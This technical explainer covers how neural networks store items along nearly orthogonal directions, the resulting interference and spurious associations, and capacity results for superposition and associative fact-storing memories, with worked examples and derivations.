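# Spurious Associations Between Unrelated Things in Neural Network Representations, and How Nearly Orthogonal Directions Store Facts About Individual Items

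## What it means for a model to link two unrelated things

Neural networks sometimes link unrelated things. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model continued with "school bus driver". American school buses are yellow, but liking yellow is hardly evidence that a man drives one.

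To explain such links, researchers study how networks store information about individual items, such as people, places, words, and even single training examples. A network represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers. Large models handle far more items than their vectors have entries, so they give the items directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. This lets a network keep separate facts about a huge number of items, but it also leaves small overlaps between unrelated ones. These overlaps are one of at least four possible causes of false links.

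### How a language model turns text into probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, trace the path of one token through a transformer, the standard design for language models. The model first looks the token up in a table called the embedding, which holds one learned vector per token. This vector carries general information about the token but nothing about the words around it. It then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, and every layer adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its value at a given point a hidden state.

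Attention layers move information between positions in the text. When GPT-4o is about to name the man's job, attention can bring forward information about "yellow" from the previous sentence. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. The nonlinear function is often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Researchers often credit MLP layers with recalling facts, such as which sport Michael Jordan played.

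After the last block comes the unembedding, a table with one vector for each possible output token. The model compares the final hidden state $h$ with each of these vectors by a dot product: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product of $h$ with the vector $u_i$ is the score, or logit, of token $i$. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

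$$z_i = u_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The ratio of two words' probabilities, $p_i/p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$, depends only on the difference between their scores. If the word "yellow" raises the score of "bus" by 0.7 and leaves the score of "teacher" unchanged, the odds of "bus" against "teacher" roughly double. A modest change in a hidden state can therefore change the model's answer.

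A dot product scales with the lengths of the vectors, so researchers who care only about direction divide by those lengths to get the cosine similarity, $\cos(a,b) = a \cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors that are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Nearly orthogonal vectors have a cosine close to 0 but not exactly 0.

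Language models cannot avoid some overlap between token vectors. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries while its vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, so most of the token vectors must overlap with others. A hidden state that points towards one token will therefore also slightly change the scores of some unrelated tokens.

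### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

Like tokens, features have directions, which are vectors of length one. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents along such a direction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, one of which became active when a text or image involved the Golden Gate Bridge.

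Work of this kind assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a hidden state is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The hypothesis does not hold everywhere. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes evidence that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than one direction.

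Superposition means representing more features or items than there are dimensions, by using directions that overlap slightly. Shi and colleagues define it by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to within a stated error. Without the second condition, a network that overlapped its vectors and lost the information in them would also qualify. Superposition causes interference, the unwanted signal that one direction adds to the readout of another because the two overlap.

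People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that neurons are polysemantic because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. This may well explain much of polysemanticity, but a network can have polysemantic neurons without any superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, one along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Each neuron responds to both features, but the dot product of the two directions is zero, so the features do not interfere. Rotating the space by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron.

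Chance in training can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues review work on networks that had enough dimensions to give every feature its own. The random starting weights still put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there. They add that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause. This is a problem for the superposition account, because *Toy Models of Superposition* relied on observations of polysemantic neurons as its best check against real networks. A neuron that responds to both poetry and dice is not, by itself, evidence that the directions for poetry and dice overlap.

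### Links in geometry, in behaviour and in cause

A spurious association is a link, in a model's representations or its behaviour, between two things that have no connection in meaning or in fact. In the yellow example, the link between yellow and school buses is real, but nothing supports the step from a man's taste to his job. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) reports that in all nine models tested, the effect persisted when the taste belonged to one person and the question concerned another. This weakens the defence that the answer is a reasonable guess about the man's character. That defence assumes that someone fond of yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus.

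Some overlaps carry real information and so aren't spurious. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference. Marine biology and abstract algebra almost never come up in the same text, so a model can reuse the same dimensions for both and use context to determine which one is meant. This overlap is incidental. The overlap between the days of the week is structural, because they share a space that the model needs to represent their order.

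Researchers who report a link between two things may mean a geometric, behavioural or causal one. A geometric link is an overlap between two vectors, usually measured by cosine similarity. A behavioural link exists when mentioning one thing makes the model more likely to mention the other, compared with a matched prompt that leaves the first thing out. Testing for it requires no access to the model's internals. A causal link exists when changing the representation of one thing inside the model changes what the model does with the other. The usual test is steering, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of one direction to the hidden state and observes the output.

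Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features with unrelated descriptions in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They measured the cosine between the directions in each pair, then steered the model with one of the two features. This moved the model's predictions towards tokens typical of the other feature, and the effect was stronger when the cosine was larger.

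A cosine alone does not show whether a link between two features affects a model's behaviour, as a small example from Shi and colleagues illustrates. Two features share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down, so their cosine is −1, as strong an overlap as two directions can have. A readout with a ReLU on each side still recovers both features correctly when at most one is active, because the ReLU removes the negative signal. The geometric link therefore has no effect on behaviour if the two features never occur together.

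A model can also link two things whose vectors don't overlap. Let $k$ and $v$ be orthogonal unit vectors, and let a layer contain the matrix $W = v k^{\top}$. Given $k$ as input, the layer produces $Wk = v$, even though the cosine between $k$ and $v$ is zero. A weight matrix that maps stored keys to their values in this way is an associative memory. It can store true and false associations equally well, so a search for overlapping vectors would miss any spurious link of this type.

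Steering has its own weakness because experimenters often push features much harder than any real text would. Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can drive the output, but we can infer little from it about how much the feature contributes to an ordinary conversation. The strength of a causal effect also need not follow the geometry. When Gong and colleagues steered with a different kind of vector, computed from the gradients of typical tokens, the effects were about ten times as large but barely depended on the cosine between the features.

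### Where a spurious link could come from

The simplest explanation is that the two vectors overlap by accident, because the model has too few dimensions to keep every vector separate and its random starting weights happened to put these two close together. If that is right, the overlap should be unrelated to what appeared together in the training data, and it should generally shrink in a wider model. Above all, two models that start from different random weights should share the overlap only by chance.

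Stevinson and colleagues tested something close to this last prediction. They trained small classifiers with more classes than hidden dimensions, repeating the training from different random starts. When the inputs were statistically independent, the arrangement of the class directions varied widely between networks, and small input changes that caused errors in one network caused errors in another only 5% of the time. That rate rose to 33% when inputs were correlated in pairs. It reached 98% when correlations ran across all the classes, because the networks had learned nearly identical arrangements.

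Correlation in the training data is a second possible source of the link, and it leads to the opposite prediction, that models trained on similar data should share the link. We should also be able to predict the link from how often things occur together in the data, and remove it by changing the data. Results from larger networks partly fit these predictions. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starts and found that the overlaps between classes in one run correlated with those in another at 0.80 to 0.99, with cats lying closer to dogs than to less similar classes.

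However, correlation does not always bring directions closer together. In the small classifiers, inputs that occurred in pairs ended up orthogonal, which kept them from interfering. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which correlated features overlap so that the interference strengthens the signal. The data explanation predicts that models will agree, but whether two correlated things end up closer together or further apart depends on the rest of the training problem.

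Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, can also create links where the training data leave questions open. Many settings of the weights usually fit the data equally well, and the setting that gradient descent reaches determines the model's answers to those questions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that learns where some invented people live and which programming language they use, but learns only where another person, Raul, lives. The model then predicts that Raul codes in Java. Huang and colleagues trace this to gradient descent's tendency to find weight matrices with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours a few shared patterns over many separate entries.

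Gap-filling and correlation are not sharply distinct, because the data about the other people did contain a pattern, which gap-filling extended to Raul. Unlike correlation, gap-filling should also link things that never occurred together in training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned embeddings encoded such links. Repeating the same training from a new random start should produce gap-filling again, but it may disappear if the network's weights have a different form. Huang and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer with two separate matrices made the inference, while a version that merged them into one did not.

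The remaining possibility is measurement error, where the researcher's tools produce a link that isn't in the model. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people looked at the inputs that most strongly activated a given direction and found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. Their survey also describes sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Researchers can also misjudge whether two things are unrelated. Gong and colleagues compared short feature descriptions written by another language model, so a poor description could make a related pair look unrelated.

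A link that comes from measurement error should disappear when researchers use another method, and it may appear just as readily in random or untrained controls. It can still recur across models if researchers use the same flawed tool on all of them. Agreement between models is therefore good evidence against chance, but it is much less useful for distinguishing between the other explanations. Gong and colleagues found feature pairs with no obvious connection that overlapped in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Interventions built from those pairs also shifted the outputs of much larger Llama and Gemma models in the predicted direction. When the researchers later looked for subtler relations of meaning, these explained only a minority of the pairs. The researchers had selected the pairs because they recurred, so the result doesn't show how common such pairs are. But chance is a poor explanation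 for these particular pairs, and the effect on models outside the original two makes a pure measurement error less likely. Shared patterns in the training data, gap-filling, and an unrecognised connection in meaning all remain possible.

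## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space, and how much they interfere

The directions for two unrelated items should overlap about as much as two random directions do. This overlap is easy to calculate, and it gives a baseline for judging cosines measured in real models. The running example is a hypothetical model that gives each of 50,000 items its own random direction in hidden states with 4,096 entries, the size used in Llama 3 8B.

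### The overlap between random directions

Let $a$ and $b$ be random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. Rotating the whole space does not change the angle between them, so we can turn it until $a$ lies along the first axis. The cosine is then simply the first entry of $b$. The squares of $b$'s $d$ entries add up to 1, and no entry differs from the others on average, so each square averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely. The cosine therefore averages zero, and its typical size (the square root of its average square) is

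$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\cos^2(a,b)]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ this is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts two random directions about one degree away from a right angle.

Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, explain the effect with a globe. Far more of its surface lies near the equator than near the North Pole, so a random point is likely to be roughly 90° from the pole. Each extra dimension strengthens this tendency. In a large space, even an angle of 80° is rare enough to be notable. Its cosine is 0.17, eleven times the typical value in the running example. They also warn that two words can both be close to a third without being close to each other, as "gin" and "silicate" are both close to "glass" but unrelated.

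The typical cosine is a poor guide to the largest one. The chance that a random cosine exceeds $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-dt^2/2}$, so among $N$ candidates the largest cosine with a given item lies near the value of $t$ at which $N e^{-dt^2/2} = 1$:

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}.$$

When one item is compared with 50,000 candidates, the largest cosine expected by chance is about 0.07. Across all 1.25 billion pairs in the full list, it is about 0.10. Whether a cosine of 0.07 is surprising therefore depends on how a researcher found the pair. A search through all 50,000 items for the one closest to "yellow" would turn up such a value by chance. If the researcher had chosen the pair in advance, 0.07 would be more than four times the typical size, and chance would be a poor explanation.

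### How many directions fit

The same reasoning shows how many directions fit within a fixed tolerance. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof. They build $N$ vectors whose entries are $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ at random. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$, and there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair does so is below $N^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Whenever this number is at most 1, a set with no such pair must exist. This holds for every $N$ up to

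$$N = e^{d\mu^2/4}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the count, to nearly 800 million. Doubling the tolerance instead raises the count to about $6 \times 10^{17}$. These counts are lower bounds, but a result that Noga Alon published in 2003 implies that the true maximum cannot grow much faster than exponentially.

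Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved a closely related fact about distances in 1984. For any $N$ points and any error $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a linear map $f$ into a space of order $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions that nearly preserves the distance between every two points $x$ and $y$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\|x-y\|^2 \le \|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\|x-y\|^2.$$

The number of dimensions the points started in does not matter. This lemma gives nearly orthogonal directions when applied to $N$ perpendicular unit vectors in $N$ dimensions, plus the origin. The map barely changes the vectors' lengths or the distances between them, so their dot products stay within $2\varepsilon$ of zero.

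Welch showed in 1974 that some overlap is unavoidable. For any $N$ unit vectors in fewer than $N$ dimensions,

$$\max_{i \ne j} |a_i \cdot a_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}.$$

The proof, which Shi and colleagues review, starts from the table of all dot products. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to $N$, and the table has rank at most $d$. The squares of all its entries must therefore add up to at least $N^2/d$. Subtracting the squares of the diagonal entries and averaging over the remaining entries gives the Welch bound.

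In the running example, the bound is 0.015. Random directions come close to it on average, with a mean squared overlap only 9% above the minimum, but their worst pair overlaps by 0.10, nearly seven times the bound. Training could therefore separate the worst pairs much further, but it could barely reduce the average overlap.

### Adding several items together

A hidden state usually has to represent several items at once, and a network may not be able to tell which items are in a sum even if each pair of vectors overlaps only slightly. Suppose the model adds the vectors of $k$ items to get $h$, then scores every item $i$ by the dot product $a_i \cdot h$. An absent item should score 0, but its actual score is the sum of $k$ random cosines, each typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. The variances of independent errors add, so the noise on this score is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. A present item scores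 1 from its own vector, plus noise from the other $k-1$.

Noise of this size matters because so many absent items compete. The highest score among them is about $\sqrt{2k \ln N/d}$, which reaches 1 when

$$k = \frac{d}{2 \ln N} \approx 190.$$

At that point the best-scoring absent item looks like an ordinary present one. Errors begin earlier, because the scores of present items fluctuate too and some fall well below 1. Applying the same approximation to both groups gives these values:

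| Items added | Noise on an absent item | Highest absent score | Lowest present score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 70 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 190 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The two groups meet at around 70 items. The approximation slightly overstates the extremes, so the first mistakes would come a little later, but still well before 190.

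### What a fixed linear readout requires

Those figures are for a typical set of items, and some sets do much worse. Adding the roughly nine items that overlap most with an absent item would push its score past 0.5, while adding nine random items would usually move it by only about 0.05.

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a network needs if the readout must work for every possible set. In their framework each feature has a representation vector $a_i$, which the network adds when the feature is present, and a probe vector $b_i$, which reads the feature's value back. For any list of feature values $z$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries, each between −1 and 1, every reading must be accurate to within $\varepsilon$:

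$$\Big| b_i \cdot \sum_j z_j a_j - z_i \Big| < \varepsilon.$$

Order $k^2 \log N$ dimensions are enough for $N$ features if any $k$ overlaps must add up to less than a fixed $\varepsilon$. This holds when every overlap is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, so setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ in the packing argument gives the result. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

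They also prove that nearly this many dimensions are necessary, on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(N/k)$. With too few dimensions, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. By a theorem from graph theory, some probe must then overlap noticeably with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so in an input containing $k$ features with same-sign overlaps, the interference would add up and make the probe's reading inaccurate.

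Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, needs only order $k\log(N/k)$ dimensions because its decoders consider all the features together. A standard decoder searches all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed hidden state and picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. This lets it distinguish active features from interference caused by other features. A fixed linear readout takes one dot product per feature and cannot remove the interference. Adding a bias and a ReLU barely helps, because neither can reverse the order of two scores. The ReLU can still make particular arrangements work, but Garg and colleagues show that the nearly quadratic growth in $k$ remains.

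The quadratic bound may seem to contradict the running example, where the limit on $k$ grew in proportion to $d$. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, resolves this by separating a guarantee for every set from a guarantee for one set fixed in advance. With random directions and no other noise, a fixed set of $k$ items needs only

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2N}{\delta}$$

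dimensions to keep every error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the running example, this covers 31 items with a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. The argument from the worst pair, which protects every possible set, covers only four.

The weaker guarantee seems closer to what a language model needs, since the combinations in ordinary text are not chosen to be as confusing as possible. But Vompa assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which items occur together. In a trained model, correlations in the text help shape the directions, so its readout could be better or worse than the formula predicts. A model with several layers could also do part of a nonlinear search, but nobody knows to what extent language models do this.

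The framework of Garg and colleagues also shows that a large cosine between two items' representation vectors need not cause interference. Suppose we add the same long vector to every representation vector, and another long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every probe. All the representation vectors then point in almost the same direction, but the readings stay accurate because the probes barely respond to the shared part. If representation vectors and probes must all have length one, accurate readout requires the representation vectors to be nearly orthogonal. A spurious link depends on the overlap between one item's representation and the other item's probe, which researchers miss if they compare only the representations.

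### Interference and the loss of language models

If interference makes predictions worse, wider models should predict better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured how much better, first in a small network that compresses and reconstructs a long list of features. When the network represented all the features along overlapping directions, its reconstruction error, or loss, fell roughly as $1/d$ as its width $d$ grew. An active feature $j$ adds an error of about $a_i \cdot a_j$, the overlap between the two features' directions, to the reading of feature $i$. The loss counts the square of this error, and squared overlaps average about $1/d$.

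This result held for many distributions of feature frequency, though not when a few features were far more common than the rest. In networks that kept only the most frequent features, the loss instead depended on how often the dropped features occurred.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they found that the mean squared cosine between unembedding vectors fell roughly as $1/d$. They also fitted the models' losses with the formula

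$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\alpha}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ covers whatever does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss changes with size, implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but this does not establish that interference is the cause. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues could only argue that width and depth should contribute similar amounts. They also mention an earlier theory that predicts the same $1/d$ law from averaging over many noisy parts, although they think it applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. A stronger test would change the amount of interference directly and check whether the loss changes as predicted. The measured overlaps are even weaker evidence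 that training arranged the vectors well, because the squared overlaps of random vectors also fall as $1/d$.

### Random concepts and learned structure

Researchers often treat average interference close to the Welch minimum as a sign of efficient learning. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined this inference by computing the interference that remains under the best linear readout of a set of directions, then dividing it by the theoretical minimum. The ratio equals 1 exactly when every direction receives the same amount of interference from the others. Random sets of directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

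Forty sets of directions from released sparse autoencoders and MLP layers all interfered more than random sets of the same shape, scoring between 1.0055 and 1.2018. To test whether the autoencoders caused this, Borobia and colleagues compared ten layers of a trained model with the same layers of a randomly initialised copy. Autoencoders trained on the copy scored at most 1.0065, so most of the extra interference came from what the model had learned.

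In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) reported that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that the same holds for other nested categories. They also found that categories such as the kinds of animal form a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron in more dimensions.

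*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that almost any set of concepts would give these results. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues transform the unembedding vectors so that they spread equally in all directions, which pushes them towards orthogonality. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, the vectors can become exactly orthogonal. Suppose that tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ belong to an invented category, "blegg", and that $a$ alone belongs to a subcategory, "lant". Taking each category's vector to be the average of its members gives

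$$\Big(a - \tfrac{a+b+c}{3}\Big) \cdot \tfrac{a+b+c}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

The predicted right angle appears even though the categories mean nothing.

The critics then ran the original code on lists of unrelated words, including one with "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". They found the same right angles and simplices, and found both again with untrained unembedding vectors. The simplices form because nearly orthogonal vectors of similar length are all about the same distance apart.

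The criticised authors conceded that their first version lacked adequate baselines and added several. They argued that a large number of dimensions alone cannot explain the right angles. If the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" were merely orthogonal and equally long, subtracting "animal" from "mammal" would give a vector with a cosine of −0.71 with "animal", not 0. Replacing the broad category with a random one made the right angle disappear. Shuffling the words among the vectors preserved it, because the narrower category's words still belonged to the broader one, as in the "blegg" example. The authors therefore estimated the two categories' vectors from separate words. The right angle then disappeared for shuffled words but remained for unshuffled ones.

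This answers half of the objection well, since random word lists cannot reproduce the last result. The simplices are still weak evidence, because random categories form them too. The authors replied that their contribution was a way of giving concept vectors a meaningful length, but that does not explain why random categories form simplices.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) supports the earlier view that the hierarchy is real but explains it differently, predicting the arrangement from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, the directions of greatest variation separate broad categories first and finer ones later. Large language models show much the same pattern, which does not depend on exact right angles between concepts.

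## Theory of storing facts in the weights between item vectors

Nearly orthogonal vectors let a network distinguish items, but to store facts, the network must also link those items. If Paris and France each have a vector, the weights must map one vector to the other. In 1972, Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described a memory that stores such links in a matrix, and researchers now use it as a model of how language models recall facts. It explains how a question about one item can also retrieve traces of others, and how many facts the matrix can store before those traces cause errors.

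### One matrix as a memory

Give each fact a key $k_i$, the vector of the item in question, and a value $v_i$, the vector of the answer, all of length one. The matrix $v_i k_i^{\top}$ turns $k_i$ into $v_i$. Kohonen's memory stores $N$ facts by adding up $N$ such matrices, a recipe known as the Hebbian rule:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

To ask about item $j$, we multiply $W$ by its key:

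$$W k_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j) = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i.$$

The first term is the right answer. The remaining sum is interference, which papers on associative memory call crosstalk. It contains every other stored value, weighted by the overlap between that value's key and the key being looked up. Orthogonal keys would remove the crosstalk but limit the memory to $d$ facts. The network takes the dot product of the output with every value vector and picks the value with the highest score, much as a language model scores tokens with its unembedding.

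Suppose a network stores the favourite colours of three people. Ann and Anna have overlapping keys because their names are similar, and orange lies between red and yellow:

| Person | Key | Colour | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 0, 0) | red | (1, 0) |
| Anna | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | yellow | (0, 1) |
| Omar | (0, 0, 1) | orange | (0.8, 0.6) |

The Hebbian rule gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

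Ann's key picks out the first column, $(1, 0.8)$, which is red plus 0.8 times yellow. Red scores 1, yellow 0.8 and orange $0.8 + 0.48 = 1.28$, so the memory returns orange for Ann. Orange is Omar's colour, although his key is orthogonal to Ann's. Crosstalk from Anna added yellow to Ann's red, and the sum happened to lie close to the direction of orange.

The vectors themselves allow a correct memory. This matrix returns all three colours exactly:

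$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.33 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 1.67 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Such a matrix exists whenever the keys are linearly independent (no key is a weighted sum of the others), even if they overlap heavily. The wrong answer about Ann therefore comes from the Hebbian rule, not from the matrix having too little capacity.

### How many facts fit in one matrix

With random keys and values, we can estimate the limit. When the question concerns item $j$, a wrong value $v_l$ scores

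$$v_l \cdot W k_j = \sum_i (v_l \cdot v_i)(k_i \cdot k_j).$$

Almost every term is the product of two random cosines, each about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so a typical term is about $1/d$. Adding $N$ of them with random signs gives a score of about $\sqrt{N}/d$. A stored fact disturbs this score only to the degree that its key overlaps with $k_j$ and its value overlaps with $v_l$. Because both overlaps are needed, the memory can store far more than $d$ facts.

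The largest of $N$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2N \ln N}/d$, by the same reasoning as for the largest of many random cosines. The right answer scores about 1. The two are equal when

$$\frac{N \ln N}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

so the capacity grows in proportion to $d^2/\log N$.

This estimate is for a typical question, but a perfect memory must answer all $N$ correctly. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that 1/2 is still the exact limit for the best possible matrix as $N$ and $d$ grow. A matrix that answers every question correctly almost certainly exists below this limit and almost certainly doesn't exist above it.

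To prove the first half, they build such a matrix. They apply the Hebbian rule to most of the dimensions, find the few questions whose answers are wrong or right by only a small margin, and use the remaining dimensions to store corrections for only those questions. They prove the second half by contradiction. A perfect matrix would have to satisfy $(v_j - v_l) \cdot W k_j > 0$ for every question $j$ and every wrong value $l$. Past the limit, one can multiply some of these inequalities by positive numbers and add them so that the left side cancels, which gives the contradiction $0 > 0$.

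The Hebbian rule alone reaches only $N \ln N/d^2 = 1/8$. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) explains why the best matrix does better. Under the Hebbian rule, the scores of the right answers vary widely, so some fall below a competitor while others are higher than they need to be. The best matrix puts nearly all of them just above the largest competing score.

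For $d = 4{,}096$, the formulas give these capacities:

| Memory | Facts stored without error |
|---|---|
| Exactly orthogonal vectors | 4,096 |
| Hebbian rule, random vectors | about 174,000 |
| Best matrix, random vectors | about 630,000 |

These numbers come from a formula that is exact only in the limit of infinite size, and both teams found that smaller networks store more than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, $d^2 \approx N(2\ln N - 3\ln\ln N)$, which would raise the last figure to roughly 860,000.

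The limit also assumes that each item has a different answer. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that the capacity of a single matrix can fall to about $d$ when items share answers. Many real facts have shared answers. For example, thousands of towns are in France.

The output for an unfamiliar key consists entirely of crosstalk, but some value still gets the highest score because the memory has no built-in way to return nothing. For a Hebbian memory filled to its limit of 1/8, that score is about $\sqrt{2/8} = 0.5$, half as high as for a stored fact. A question about the job of a man who likes yellow is a similar case because no stored fact settles it, though crosstalk is only one possible source of the answer "school bus driver".

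### Beyond the limit

In Giorlandino and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell sharply once the number of facts passed the limit. The right value usually loses first place to another value without dropping far down the ranking. Barnfield and colleagues estimate how far it drops under the Hebbian rule. With $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions and 1.7 million stored facts, the right value typically outscores 99.9% of its rivals, but about 1,300 still score higher. With $d^2$, or 16.8 million, facts, it typically outscores only 84%.

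A matrix trained for this looser goal can store more facts. Barnfield and colleagues require the right value to score higher than the average of the highest-scoring wrong values, rather than higher than every wrong value. If that average covers the top 1% of wrong values, their formula gives a limit of about $0.12\,d^2$, or 2.1 million facts, for meeting the requirement on nearly all questions. Such a shortlist could still be useful inside a language model, because later layers can combine it with other evidence.

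With random vectors, a wrong value that ranks first does so by chance and need not be related to the item or the right answer. An overfull memory of this kind would therefore produce spurious associations.

### Storing facts in an MLP layer

An MLP layer can reduce crosstalk with its nonlinear function. Nichani and colleagues show how with a layer whose first matrix is random and whose second matrix they compute from the facts. For a wide enough layer, the output is approximately

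$$F(k_j) \approx \sum_i (k_i \cdot k_j)^q\, v_i,$$

where the power $q$ depends on the width. This is the Hebbian memory again, except that each overlap now appears raised to a power. An overlap of 1 stays at 1, while an overlap of 0.1 falls to 0.01 when squared. Large overlaps shrink more slowly. In the colour example, the fifth power reduces the overlap between Ann and Anna from 0.8 to 0.33, which lowers orange's score to just under 1 and makes red the answer again.

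They prove that a layer with $m$ neurons can store $N$ facts about items with vectors of length $d$ if $md$ exceeds $N$ times some power of $\log N$. The layer has $2md$ parameters, so its capacity is nearly proportional to its parameter count. Widening the layer adds capacity without lengthening the item vectors. They also train linear memories and MLPs on sets of increasing size and record the largest set each can store with at least 99% accuracy. The number of parameters needed grows in proportion to $N \log N$.

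No method of storage can improve on that growth rate by more than a constant factor. There are $N^N$ ways to assign one of $N$ answers to each of $N$ items, and the network needs a different setting of its weights for each. If every parameter holds $b$ bits, $P$ parameters have $2^{bP}$ settings, so

$$P \ge \frac{N \log_2 N}{b}.$$

The proof by Nichani and colleagues leaves a large gap above this minimum. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that it guarantees fewer facts per parameter than the optimum by a factor of order $(\log N)^{11}$. For 630,000 facts, that expression exceeds a trillion. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how capacity grows, but of little use for estimating how many facts a particular layer can hold.

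### Which value vectors are hard to tell apart

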